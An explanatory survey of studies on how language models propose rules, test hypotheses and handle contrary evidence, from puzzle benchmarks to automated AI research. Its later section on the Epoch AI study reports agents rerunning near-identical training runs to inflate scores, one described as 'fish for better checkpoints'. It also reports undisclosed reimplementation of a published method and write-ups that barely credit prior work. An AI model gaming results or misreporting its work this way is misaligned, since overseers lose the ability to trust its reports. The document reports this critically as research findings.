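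One later model has nearly closed the gap without this help. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave models and people four objects, let them choose their own tests, and then asked which objects mattered and which of the two rules applied.

| | "And" problems fully solved | "Or" problems fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
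| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on "and" rules, but the other models still did much worse on them than on "or" rules. In the earlier study, DeepSeek's reasoning model was almost perfect when given ideal data, so its low score here is probably due more to poor exploration than to poor inference, although the two studies may have used different versions of the model.

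Adults also did better than earlier experiments would suggest, which Samiei and colleagues attribute to the adults' freedom to choose tests. On "and" problems, 69% of people who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's, and only 12% succeeded. As with GPT-4o and its list of old queries, choosing a test helped most when the result of that test came back immediately.

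All these experiments use rules that the experimenters expect the solver to know. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) changed the rule partway through without telling the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that this could happen. They added a monitor that checked for signs that a reliable rule had stopped working, then sent the agent a message that the rule seemed to have changed, with steps for investigating. This kept agents from settling too early on an outdated rule. But the engineers had written the hypothesis that the rule had changed themselves, and 94% of the improvement in accuracy came from a separate addition, a fixed plan for exploring, combining objects, reflecting and verifying. The system provided no reliable benefit when the order of the objects mattered or the machine worked only some of the time, even though it had monitors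 for both possibilities.

### How closely models resemble people

GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that models learned the preference for "or" from text written by adults. In a version of the task that Lucas and colleagues had given to children and undergraduates, most models answered like the adults. The similarity doesn't prove a common cause, but it extends to other rules.

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested language models on a task in which people learn an invented word such as "wudsy" by seeing which objects it describes. The word might mean "blue", "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in the set". The best existing models of how people learn such words are Bayesian programs that build rules from logical operations researchers choose in advance, such as "and", "or" and "not". Language models have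 no such preset operations, but over four experiments they matched human behaviour at least as well as the Bayesian programs did. They also made different predictions about which rules people infer, so they don't seem to be implementing the same procedure.

This result is compatible with the failures in the other experiments because Loo and colleagues measured how well models fit human behaviour, and a model that fits well reproduces people's mistakes along with their successes. If people find a rule hard to think of, a model that closely resembles them will too, so asking it for a second opinion will be less useful.

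### Telling unfamiliar rules from hard ones

A model may miss a rule made of unusual operations because the operations are unusual, or because the rule is long, intricate or poorly supported by the examples. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare tasks that are equally difficult and differ only in familiarity, as Wu and colleagues did with sums in base 9 and base 10.

The blicket experiment comes closest. Its "and" and "or" rules are mirror images, the ideal searcher solves both in about the same number of steps, and models given the searcher's data don't have to explore. GPT-4o still has trouble with "and" under those conditions, which is good evidence that it prefers "or". The experiment doesn't show that this preference comes from how often "or" appeared in the training data, because nobody varied that.

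INABHYD does the reverse. Its categories are equally unfamiliar in every problem, and its logical forms, such as "every X is a Y", are equally ordinary, so the sharp fall in accuracy as the problems get larger must come mainly from difficulty. Anyone who saw a similar fall on problems with unusual operations could easily blame the operations, even if difficulty were the cause.

The list functions and ARC puzzles don't separate the two causes, because their rules differ in both length and the operations they use. Parab and colleagues found that the functions the model could seldom describe were also the ones it could seldom program (a correlation of 0.93 across functions), but either cause would produce this pattern. Human scores provide a rough check. The pipeline's average accuracy was close to people's (48.7% against 52.1%), but it failed badly on some functions where its results diverged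 from theirs. Difficulty alone doesn't explain these failures well, although people also find some operations more familiar than others. Geng and colleagues' Bayesian algorithms rule out another explanation, that the examples contained too little information, but their study didn't measure how familiar each function was.

The concept-listing experiment gives more direct evidence about what models propose. When GPT-4o solved a problem only after considering another concept, the rule was in its hypothesis space and it could write the program, but it had seldom proposed the rule under ordinary sampling. Lee and colleagues' gains of 3.3 to 5.0 percentage points are a low estimate of how many failures happen this way, because GPT-4o had to think of the concepts itself.

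## How language models test their guesses and respond to contrary evidence

A model that rarely proposes the right rule can still reach it if its tests show that its first guesses are wrong and it then generates a better one. But a model that chooses its own tests may pick ones that its guess is sure to pass, or fail to recognize when a result contradicts the guess.

In an informal pilot at the end of 2024, eleven language models looked for ten hidden rules about lists of whole numbers, such as "no number appears twice". Nine models found one rule or none, and the best found four. The prompt included repeated instructions to try to falsify their ideas, but the models did so inconsistently. When a result contradicted a proposed rule, some models kept the rule and added an exception for that case. Success sometimes depended on whether one of a model's first ideas happened to be close to the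 true rule.

### Wason's puzzle with new rules

Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a larger version of Wason's puzzle, with 16 hidden rules in four groups of four. One group consists of "all prime numbers", "never increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime", and the triple 79-43-31 fits all four. Each group has five starting triples, and each triple is used once with each of the group's four rules as the answer, which makes 80 games.

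Each game lasts up to 45 rounds. In each round, the model guesses the hidden rule, proposes a triple and is told whether the triple fits the rule, but not whether its guess is right. A game counts as solved if any guess matches the hidden rule, even if the model later drops it. Unlike Wason's students, the models never have to decide when they are sure.

The incompatible-to-compatible ratio (I:C) is the total number of negative tests across all 80 games divided by the total number of positive tests. To classify each test, a second language model turns the first model's guess into a short program, which then runs on the next triple the first model proposes. The test is positive if the program accepts the triple and negative if it doesn't. Counting stops at the first correct guess in each game.

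One of the researchers checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197. An unsolved game contributes 45 tests and a quickly solved one only a few, so the ratio mostly reflects how a model behaves in the games it fails.

The study counts eleven models, but three appear twice, with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons at length before each move. The table shows six of the eleven, with I:C in brackets. The last two columns are for prompts borrowed from psychology.

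| Model | Games solved, plain prompt | With the "opposites" prompt | With the two-rule prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| Qwen3-32B, not thinking | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |
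| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | 6% (0.35) | 6% (0.30) | 8% (0.57) |

With the plain prompt, every model ran more positive tests than negative ones. Models with a higher ratio tended to solve more games, which matches what Wason saw in his students.

GPT-4o's 11% success rate overstates how well it learns from tests. In every game it solved with the plain prompt, its first guess was correct, before it had tested anything. In the other games, it never found the correct rule, even after 45 tests per game.

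### Thinking longer without testing differently

Negative testing does not seem to be the main thing that separates good searchers from bad ones, because thinking mode raised the success rate of three Qwen3 models while lowering their ratio of negative to positive tests. For Qwen3-32B, success rose from 33% to 41% while the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, or from one negative test for every two positive tests to one for every seven. The two smaller models also solved more games with a lower ratio.

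Qwen3-32B learned much more from its tests with thinking turned on, even though a far smaller share of those tests were negative. Without thinking, it solved 26 of the 80 games, 18 of them on the first guess, so testing led it to only eight more rules. With thinking, it solved 33 games, 12 of them on the first guess, so it found 21 rules after it had begun to test.

The thinking model may simply have been better at working out which rules fitted the answers so far, or at coming up with new rules. It wrote about 1,000 tokens per turn, compared with about seven without thinking. Some of the non-thinking model's negative tests may also have been accidental. With no working, it could easily pick a triple that broke its own rule, and this would count in the ratio as an attempt at refutation.

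### Borrowing prompts from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted two methods that had helped people. In the "opposites" prompt, based on the training that Branchini and colleagues devised, they told the model to pick a feature of the example, imagine a triple that is opposite in that respect, and test it. They also told it explicitly to test triples that contradict its current idea, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this instruction from that of thinking about opposites. In the other prompt, they used the DAX and MED labels and asked for a rule for each.

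For models in thinking mode, the average success rate rose from 42% with the plain prompt to 56% with the opposites and two-rule prompts. This is the study's headline result, but it doesn't hold for the models that answered directly, whose average rose from 19% to 25% with the opposites prompt and fell to 13% with the two-rule prompt. With the two-rule prompt, Qwen3-32B without thinking solved only the eight games in which its first guess was right.

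The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 40% of rules about signs, such as "all positive", with the plain prompt and 93% with the two-rule prompt. On rules about odd and even numbers, the two-rule prompt lowered its success rate from 87% to 53%. Each percentage comes from only 15 games, but such large changes in opposite directions suggest that the two-rule prompt does more than make a model generally more likely to try to refute its guesses.

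A smaller experiment from the same study helps to explain what the prompts do. The researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules that fitted the starting triple and told them that each rule was equally likely. The models had five guesses and four tests. Qwen3-8B solved 69% of these games, compared with 21% in the main experiment with up to 45 tests, and Qwen3-32B solved 77%, compared with 41%. The list itself makes the game easier, since five different random guesses from 12 candidates would succeed 42% of the time. But it also changed how the models tested. With the plain prompt, Qwen3-32B's ratio was 1.00, up from 0.14 in the main experiment, although it had not been advised to test differently.

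The two experiments used different rules and games of very different lengths, so this comparison is rough. Still, it resembles the human results, in which people seemed to need a specific alternative in mind before choosing a triple that could refute their guess. Adding the opposites prompt to the list doubled Qwen3-32B's ratio again, to 2.05, but raised its success only from 77% to 79%. Jhaveri and colleagues think the easier game left little room for improvement. Alternatively, the opposites prompt may help largely by leading the model to consider other rules, and so add little once the list has done that.

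### Training the habit into a model

Each kind of task needs its own prompt, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried fine-tuning. They had a "teacher" model play 1,600 games with the opposites prompt and trained a "student" to imitate the moves in which the teacher chose a triple, including those from games the teacher never solved. The student saw only the plain prompt, so it had to learn to test this way without being asked.

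After training on its own moves, Qwen3-32B solved 64% of games with the plain prompt, up from 41% and slightly above the 61% it had reached with the opposites prompt. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 59% after training on moves Qwen3-32B had made with the opposites prompt, and to 44% after training on moves the larger model had made with the plain prompt. Some of the benefit therefore came from imitating a better player.

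The larger model carried the habit over to the blicket task, where its success rate rose from 57% to 77%. Adding an opposites prompt to the untrained model worked better, with a success rate of 86%. The smaller model's gains on this task were too small to distinguish from chance.

On hard mathematics problems, the pattern reversed. The models had up to five more attempts after being told that an answer was wrong. The fine-tuned small model solved 60% of problems from AIME 2025, an American school competition, compared with 33% for the original. The large model's gain, from 73% to 80%, could easily be chance. The models don't have to choose tests on these problems, because they are told when an answer is wrong. If the small model's improvement is real, training on test moves also made it more likely to abandon a failed line of reasoning.

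### When positive tests are the right ones

A low ratio is not always a fault, because positive tests can often refute a guess, as Klayman and Ha pointed out. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, like Wason's.

That is true of only some of them. One group of four contains both "at least one odd number", which seven-eighths of possible triples satisfy, and "all cube numbers", which fewer than one in 10,000 satisfy. If the answer is "all cube numbers" and a model guesses "at least one odd number", almost any positive test will prove the guess wrong. The ratio does not distinguish that sensible test from a useless one.

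*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) dealt with this by recording, for each test, how the model's hypothesis related to the true rule. Each hidden rule is a category. When the rule is "animal", for example, the model might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates. On each of 20 turns, the model either tests three more items and states its current hypothesis, or guesses the rule and learns whether it is right. Twelve models played 100 games each.

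The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the games. Models without reasoning training solved between 33% and 41%, and two small reasoning models solved only 12% and 21%. Models that relied more on positive tests tended to solve fewer games (a correlation of −0.78). Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with between 66% and 82% for models without reasoning training.

Bertolazzi and colleagues designed their games to strongly favour negative tests. The starting items always come from a small category inside the true one, which encourages guesses that are too narrow. For nearly every model, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the test turns, and on those turns only a negative test could refute it. The benchmark therefore measures how well models recover from overly narrow guesses, so it can't establish that they rely too much on positive tests in general.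 A model trained to do well on it might test badly where guesses tend to be too broad.

### Refuting a guess without finding a better one

The turn-by-turn records also show that models that refute their hypotheses more often don't necessarily solve more games. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its current hypothesis on 59% of its tests, more than any other model, but GPT-5.2-Chat solved more games with a rate of 49.5%.

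In one game that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, the starting items were "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid", and the answer was "artifact", meaning anything people have made. The model's first hypothesis was that the items all used electromagnetic coils. It tested "capacitor", "resistor" and "diode", which also fitted, so it widened the rule to electrical components. It then tested "gear", "spring" and "pulley", which fitted too. "Happiness", "freedom" and "velocity" did not, so it guessed "tangible physical objects", which was wrong.

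Its next hypothesis was that every word had two syllables. Later it found that "rock", "tree" and "river" didn't fit and guessed "man-made components of engineered systems", which was also wrong. It then guessed that every item contained the letter "o", even though "chair" and "car", which don't, had already passed a test. By turn 14 its tests had shown that "desk", "sofa" and "lamp" fitted. Dropping a few words from "man-made components of engineered systems" would have given the answer, but it tried "non-living things", words that end in a consonant and "countable nouns" until its turns ran out.

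Nine of the model's 14 tests in this game were negative, and several of those refuted its hypothesis. It had no trouble testing or giving up a rule, but failed because of the hypotheses it proposed next. In 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one hypothesis about spelling, sound or some other surface feature of the words. Lost games also had more hypotheses that overlapped the true category without lying entirely inside it, such as "carnivore" for "animal", since some plants are carnivorous.

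These lost games make it harder to interpret the link between positive testing and failure. GPT-5.2-Chat ran positive tests 20% of the time in games it won and 50% of the time in games it lost. It might well have won the lost games with negative tests, but a model may also turn to positive tests when it has run out of good ideas and is checking whether odd ones, such as "two syllables", have any support.

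### Queries that could not expose the mistake

In the puzzles so far, each test returns only yes or no. BBQ-Bench, a benchmark by Wu, Zhang and Zhang, uses functions that can return a number or a string of letters, which gives a model more information per query. It has 20 hidden functions, ten on numbers and ten on strings, such as the sum of a number's digits or the length of the longest palindrome that can be picked out of a string. After each round of queries, the model writes notes of up to 300 words, then predicts the function's output for new inputs. The model solves the task if every prediction is right.

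Gemini 3 Pro solved 92.5% of the tasks, the best result of ten models. It identified the function 3a − 10b + 5c with three queries and a cubic polynomial with four, the minimum needed to determine the coefficients even when the form of the equation is known. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 beat the 12 first-year MIT students who attempted the same tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the models because the students had to state each function in words, while the models only had to predict outputs, and the test inputs sometimes revealed the answer. For example, GPT-5.1 saw how many of the test strings contained "ab" and only then worked out that one function checked for those letters.

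The most revealing failure involved an older model, GPT-4.1, and a function that ranks a string's letters alphabetically, then moves the lowest forward one place in the alphabet, the second lowest two places, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept submitting strings whose letters were already in alphabetical order. When no letter repeats, the function treats these strings exactly as a simpler rule would, moving the first letter one place, the second two places, and so on. Both turn "abc" into "bdf". They differ on unsorted strings such as "cab", for which the true function returns "fbd" and the simpler rule gives "dce".

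GPT-4.1 adopted the simpler rule within five queries. Further sorted strings seemed to confirm it, but they couldn't distinguish the two rules because both predicted the same output. Near the end of its 20 queries, the model submitted an unsorted string that began "zyxw". The output contradicted its rule, but its notes show that it didn't notice, and it didn't revise the rule.

GPT-5.1 made a similar mistake with a function that counts how many letters in a string come later in the alphabet than their neighbours. It concluded early on that only the pattern of repeated letters mattered, so it queried strings made mostly of a's and b's. After 100 queries, its leading idea was that the function involved "ab". In such strings, a letter that comes later than its neighbours is usually a "b" after an "a", so the idea worked fairly well for the strings GPT-5.1 had chosen but was nearly useless for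 others.

### When extra data lowers the chance of a correct guess

Wu, Zhang and Zhang then looked more closely at GPT-4.1 and the letter-ranking function. They gave it only the sample inputs and outputs that come with the task, and it found the function in 13 of 200 attempts (6.5%). When it could also make up to 20 queries and try again after each one, it succeeded in four of ten runs, but in only 4 of 182 individual rounds (2.2%). If fresh attempts from the samples alone are independent, 20 of them would find the function about 74% of the time:

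1 − (1 − 0.065)^20 ≈ 0.74

On this estimate, GPT-4.1 would have done better to ignore its own experiments and keep guessing.

GPT-4.1's notes might have caused its poor performance, since they carried a false belief from one round to the next. To test this, the researchers ran ten more trials of up to 50 queries without passing the notes on. The model did even worse, with one correct guess in 219 rounds, made before it had queried anything. The researchers concluded that the data itself was distracting the model with patterns that didn't generalise.

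This result comes from one function and one fairly old model. A run stops once it succeeds, so most of the rounds come from runs that were going badly, which makes the rate per round look worse. But the drop from 6.5% to about 0.5% is large, and it agrees with Geng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten random examples.

Another benchmark tested whether models use the answers they receive when they choose what to ask next. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Interaction*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) built 96 "black boxes", including circuits, ciphers and opponents in simple games. For circuits and ciphers, they compared the normal set-up, in which a model sees each answer immediately, with one in which it sees all the answers together after its last query. A model that adapts its queries to earlier answers should do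 much better in the normal set-up, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini did about equally well in both.

Their queries show why. Given a circuit with eight inputs, o4-mini mostly switched them on one at a time, whether or not it could see the results. In both cases, it failed every question about the circuit afterwards. Yin and colleagues did no statistical analysis, and all three models date from 2025 or earlier. In Geng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o did benefit from asking its own questions, but perhaps more from processing the answers gradually than from using them to plan further questions.

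### Knowing when to commit

A model looking for a rule also has to decide when it has tested enough. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, studied this with a version of Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s in which players look for a secret rule about which cards they may play. Fifteen models each played 78 rounds. On every turn, a model played a card, was told whether the rule allowed it, stated its best guess at the rule and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. It could then make an official guess or wait. It lost one point for each turn it waited and two for each wrong official guess.

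If p is the chance that the current rule is right, an immediate guess saves one point with probability p and loses two with probability 1 − p. Guessing pays when

p > 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3

A model with accurate confidence should therefore commit once it is about 67% sure. Most models were far too confident. When they reported 80% confidence, their rules were often right only about 20% of the time. Most of them partly made up for this by waiting to commit until they reported a confidence of 8, 9 or 10 out of 10.

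Part of the overconfidence may come from strict scoring. A rule counted as right only if it agreed with the true rule about every card in 100 simulated continuations of the game, so a near miss scored zero. Another likely cause is that a model that has thought of only a few rules divides all its confidence among them, like the searcher who became certain of "any rising numbers" after considering just two possibilities.

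GPT-5.2 Pro was well calibrated and eventually solved 97% of rounds, but it was too cautious. It waited an average of 4.6 turns to commit after reaching the right rule, and ranked only fifth. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest because it was good at finding rules and committed to them at about the right time.

The game also gave some evidence that familiar rules are easier. Models found "only face cards" more easily than "only aces, twos and threes", although the two rules are equally complex when written as computer code. They averaged 25 points on "only spades" and 20 on "no spades". Hugging Face did not analyse whether models chose cards that could refute their guesses. It also had no human players, so the game can't show whether models are worse than people at knowing when to stop.

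### Where performance stood in late 2026

Newer models solve most puzzles of this kind. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, is a set of text games in which the player must discover both how the game works and how to win it. Its developers reported that the strongest model they tested won 71.4% of games overall and 40% in the two hardest tiers, and that at least one person won each game at the first attempt. A month later, *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. The model won 11 with medium reasoning effort, 16 with high and 19 with maximum.

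Schema is a harness, software that gives a model tools and controls how it works. The model has to write its theory of the game as a program. The harness runs this program on every move so far and lists each wrong prediction. When the model carries out a plan, the harness stops it at the first result that differs from the program's prediction. With these tools, GPT-6 Astra won 19, 20 and 21 of the 21 games at the three levels of effort. At medium effort, it lost 34 lives with the tools and 96 without them.

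A contradiction like the one GPT-4.1 missed would be hard to overlook in this system. Zeng and colleagues tested each part of the system by removing it and measuring the effect on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games with unexplained rules. They used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten hardest public games. The full system scored 72.9% on a measure that combines levels completed with the number of moves they took. The score fell to 62.3% without the check against past moves, to 58.8% when the model kept its theory in ordinary prose, and to 52.4% when nothing interrupted a failing plan. In that last version, 58% of moves came after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

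The check also protects against careless revision. In one game without it, the model changed its program to explain the current level better, and the share of past moves that the program predicted correctly fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. The harness can't supply a better theory, but GPT-6 Astra's high scores suggest that it can usually think of one in these games.

A model that performs well on games may still handle contrary evidence poorly elsewhere. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had ten models answer questions about fictional people and events by searching a small collection of documents. In some runs, the user began by suggesting a wrong answer. The suggestion cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points and GLM-5's by 21, but did not lower Claude Opus 5's.

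The two models that did worse failed at different stages. When given the wrong suggestion, GPT-5.6 Sol ran searches that were 41 points less likely to turn up any document supporting the right answer, so its main problem was probably its choice of searches. GLM-5's searches found such documents as often as before, so it must have left them unopened or discounted them. Some of the damage may come from deference to the user who made the suggestion, which wouldn't arise when a model tests its own idea.

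Xiao and Yu also gave models a record of ten search steps that had made no progress. Qwen3-Next was 63.5 percentage points less likely to switch to a more productive strategy after this record than after a neutral one of the same length. The drop was between 4 and 17 points for seven other models and zero for one. Describing the wasted work as the model's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference, so the models weren't defending their own earlier choices. Seeing the failed approach seems to have been enough to keep them on it, much as GPT-4.1's uninformative queries kept it from the right function.

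Telling a model to look for contrary evidence does not reliably help. In exploratory tests by Xiao and Yu, such instructions sometimes led models to open more of the contrary documents, but their accuracy fell. In other cases, accuracy rose with little change in what they opened. A model can also state the decisive objection and still not act on it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research task in which DeepSeek V4 Pro asked whether its artificial data might be harder than real data, called this plausible, and then dismissed it with three arguments that didn't address the point.

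## Whether the same bias appears in real scientific work

In the games and puzzles so far, someone already knew the rule, but in real research there is no known answer to check a model's proposal against. When the model proposes something familiar, it is hard to tell whether that is the best idea available or just the first one the model produced. Language models are also trained on textbooks, so a model that states the right law for a set of measurements may have inferred it from the data or recalled it from training.

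### Separating discovery from recall

To keep models from answering from memory, *LLM-SRBench* (2025) rewrites a standard collection of 100 physics equations in less common mathematical forms. For example, textbooks give the period of a pendulum as T = 2π√(L/g), but a problem might ask for the length instead, which is L = gT²/4π². The model gets a short description of the variables and a table of numbers, and has to find the equation.

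Rewritten equations make up 111 of the 239 problems, according to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026). The rest combine known scientific terms with invented ones. Language models propose candidate terms and judge whether the result is new, while experts judge whether it is plausible. This makes it awkward to test for a preference that language models share, since terms that one model readily invents may come readily to others too. The rewritten equations have a different weakness. *A-SR* (2026) points out that they can keep recognisable pieces of the original algebra, and that the description of the problem can also hint at the answer.

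Another way is to change the answer, as NewtonBench, by Zheng and colleagues, does by altering known physical laws while keeping their units consistent. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes it as 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics, in which an agent chooses its own experiments and must recover the hidden equation. Suppose gravity fell with the cube of distance. Doubling the distance would then divide the force by eight instead of four, so a single comparison would refute Newton's law. But over distances from 1 to 1.1 metres the two laws differ by at most 10%, and a model that experimented only in that range could keep Newton's law and still predict fairly well. It therefore matters that the benchmark checks the form of the equation. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which uses NewtonBench, a language model judges whether the submitted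 law is equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of constants, and a separate score measures prediction error on 5,000 new inputs.

Tests like these can catch a model reciting a law, but they are less useful for detecting a preference for familiar operations. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) objects that interactive physics benchmarks typically change the parameters of known laws and give the model the relevant variables, so they barely test the conceptual part of discovery. An inverse-cube law needs the same operations as an inverse-square law, so a model that never proposed anything unusual could still find it. A model might also fail on a rewritten equation just because the new version is longer. Research itself is a better place to see what models do when a problem may call for a new idea.

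### Matching a training method the models had not seen

Machine-learning researchers keep publishing methods after a model's training data ends, so an experimenter can ask the model to match one of them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and no internet access. Their task was to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one.

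The human method for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Reinforcement learning on checkable problems usually gives a model one number per attempt, so if its program crashes, the model learns that the attempt failed but not why. SDPO also turns the error message into a much more detailed training signal, with the model acting as its own teacher. Any new technique with a similar gain would have counted as a success, so the agents didn't have to rediscover SDPO.

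Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but it also slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Part of this looks like a search confined to known methods. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying techniques it already had access to. Both models' reasoning showed that their supposedly new methods were based on existing work, which their write-ups barely acknowledged.

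The transcripts also show that when the agents stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If a change has no effect and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will still be about 1.5 points above the true score on average. Both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A shortage of ideas may have led the agents to do this, but it is a failure of honesty or judgement, and a wider choice of ideas wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

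The most informative result is that models failed to match the SDPO paper's result even when they had its text or appeared to have memorised it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were released during the study, both showed signs of having memorised the paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several negative experiments. Fable 5 was given the full text of the paper in a separate run.

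Supplying the idea did not eliminate the shortfall, so execution must explain some of it. Similarly, GPT-4 could program only 45 of 100 grid puzzles when people gave it the rules. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall execution explains, because Astra is a newer model than Sol and might have scored higher even without knowing about SDPO.

### Answering two unpublished questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more open-ended work than Epoch did, with no score to aim for. The study gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time for each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

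One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to use such a model's internal workings to design an alarm that goes off when new data makes the model less accurate. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

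Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. Those hypotheses should have been poor if the agents couldn't think beyond standard methods, so this is some evidence that they could. It doesn't prove that the agents searched widely, since the experts may also have started with familiar ideas. But it indicates that the main failure came later, in what the agents did with their hypotheses.

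The agents dropped approaches very quickly. The TabPFN agent considered six and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. The personality agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but after one gave some quick positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring five hours in.

Bayes' rule shows why such quick tests are a poor reason to give up an idea. Suppose an agent thinks an idea has a 50% chance of working. A small experiment would detect a real effect 30% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. If the result is negative, the odds become

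0.50 / 0.50 × 0.70 / 0.95 ≈ 0.74

so the idea still has about a 42% chance of working. An experiment large enough to detect a real effect 90% of the time would have cut that to about 10%. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and that they began with their most ambitious ideas. An agent that works down such a list, rejecting each idea on weak evidence, will end up with its least interesting one.

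The TabPFN agent went further and argued that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could beat ordinary methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, although in Nguyen's experience the signals the agent tried do fail. The agent recommended an alarm based on the model's confidence in its predictions, which Nguyen judged to be either an existing method or part of another. So the agent did settle on a familiar idea, but it had first proposed less familiar ones and abandoned them.

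David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". This resembles the game GPT-5.2-Chat lost, in which it readily gave up wrong rules but had nothing good to replace them with. The agents could have restarted with a fresh copy of the model that had no information about the failed approaches, but they rarely did. Automated reviewers repeatedly rejected drafts, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The set-up may have encouraged this somewhat, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

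The study's coauthors disagree about the cause. Their explanations include a lack of creativity, short-sightedness, getting locked into a belief, and functional fixedness, which is difficulty seeing past the usual use of a familiar thing. Functional fixedness is the closest to the preference for familiar operations and to the habit that Luchins's water-jar solvers picked up. The logs are compatible with all of these explanations.

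A repeat of the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that premature commitment isn't the whole explanation. Sol explored for longer but still made no new contribution. It spent most of its money trying out different hypotheses and had little left to test a promising one properly. The evidence overall is thin. It covers only two questions, and the reviewers had answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

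### Choosing experiments better than experts do

Those agents were worst at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, but a later study found a model that did this better than people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight new, open-ended problems typical of research at leading AI companies. The model being tested designs each experiment, and a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result. Every model works with the same coding agent, so that programming skill isn't mistaken for scientific skill. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful GPU, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

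The study measures compute efficiency, so a researcher who reaches a human expert's score with half the experimental computing counts as twice as efficient. It recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

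This result is strong evidence against a simple version of the bias hypothesis. A researcher who kept wasting experiments on favourite ideas would need more computing than an expert, but Opus 5.5 needed less. The comparison with the best expert, even with only about three per problem, also makes the result harder to dismiss as a win over weak opponents.

It is less clear whether the model tried unfamiliar ideas. On many problems, applying known techniques in a sensible order may be the quickest way to match an expert's score, and a preference for familiar operations would then help. Jaffe and Sherburn report two trends that may be relevant. The compute efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Growth in their final scores has not accelerated in the same way, and those scores double about every 14.6 months.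 The recent jump has therefore been mostly in how efficiently models reach a given result, and less in how good their final results are.

Opus 5.5 is also newer than Opus 4.8, and at that rate of improvement a few months could explain much of the difference between this study's results and those of Kirgis and colleagues. The tasks may also matter, because in TasteVal someone else has chosen the problem and decided what counts as progress. The agents writing papers had to decide for themselves when an answer was good enough, and this was one of their mistakes.

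### Proofs that specialists did not expect

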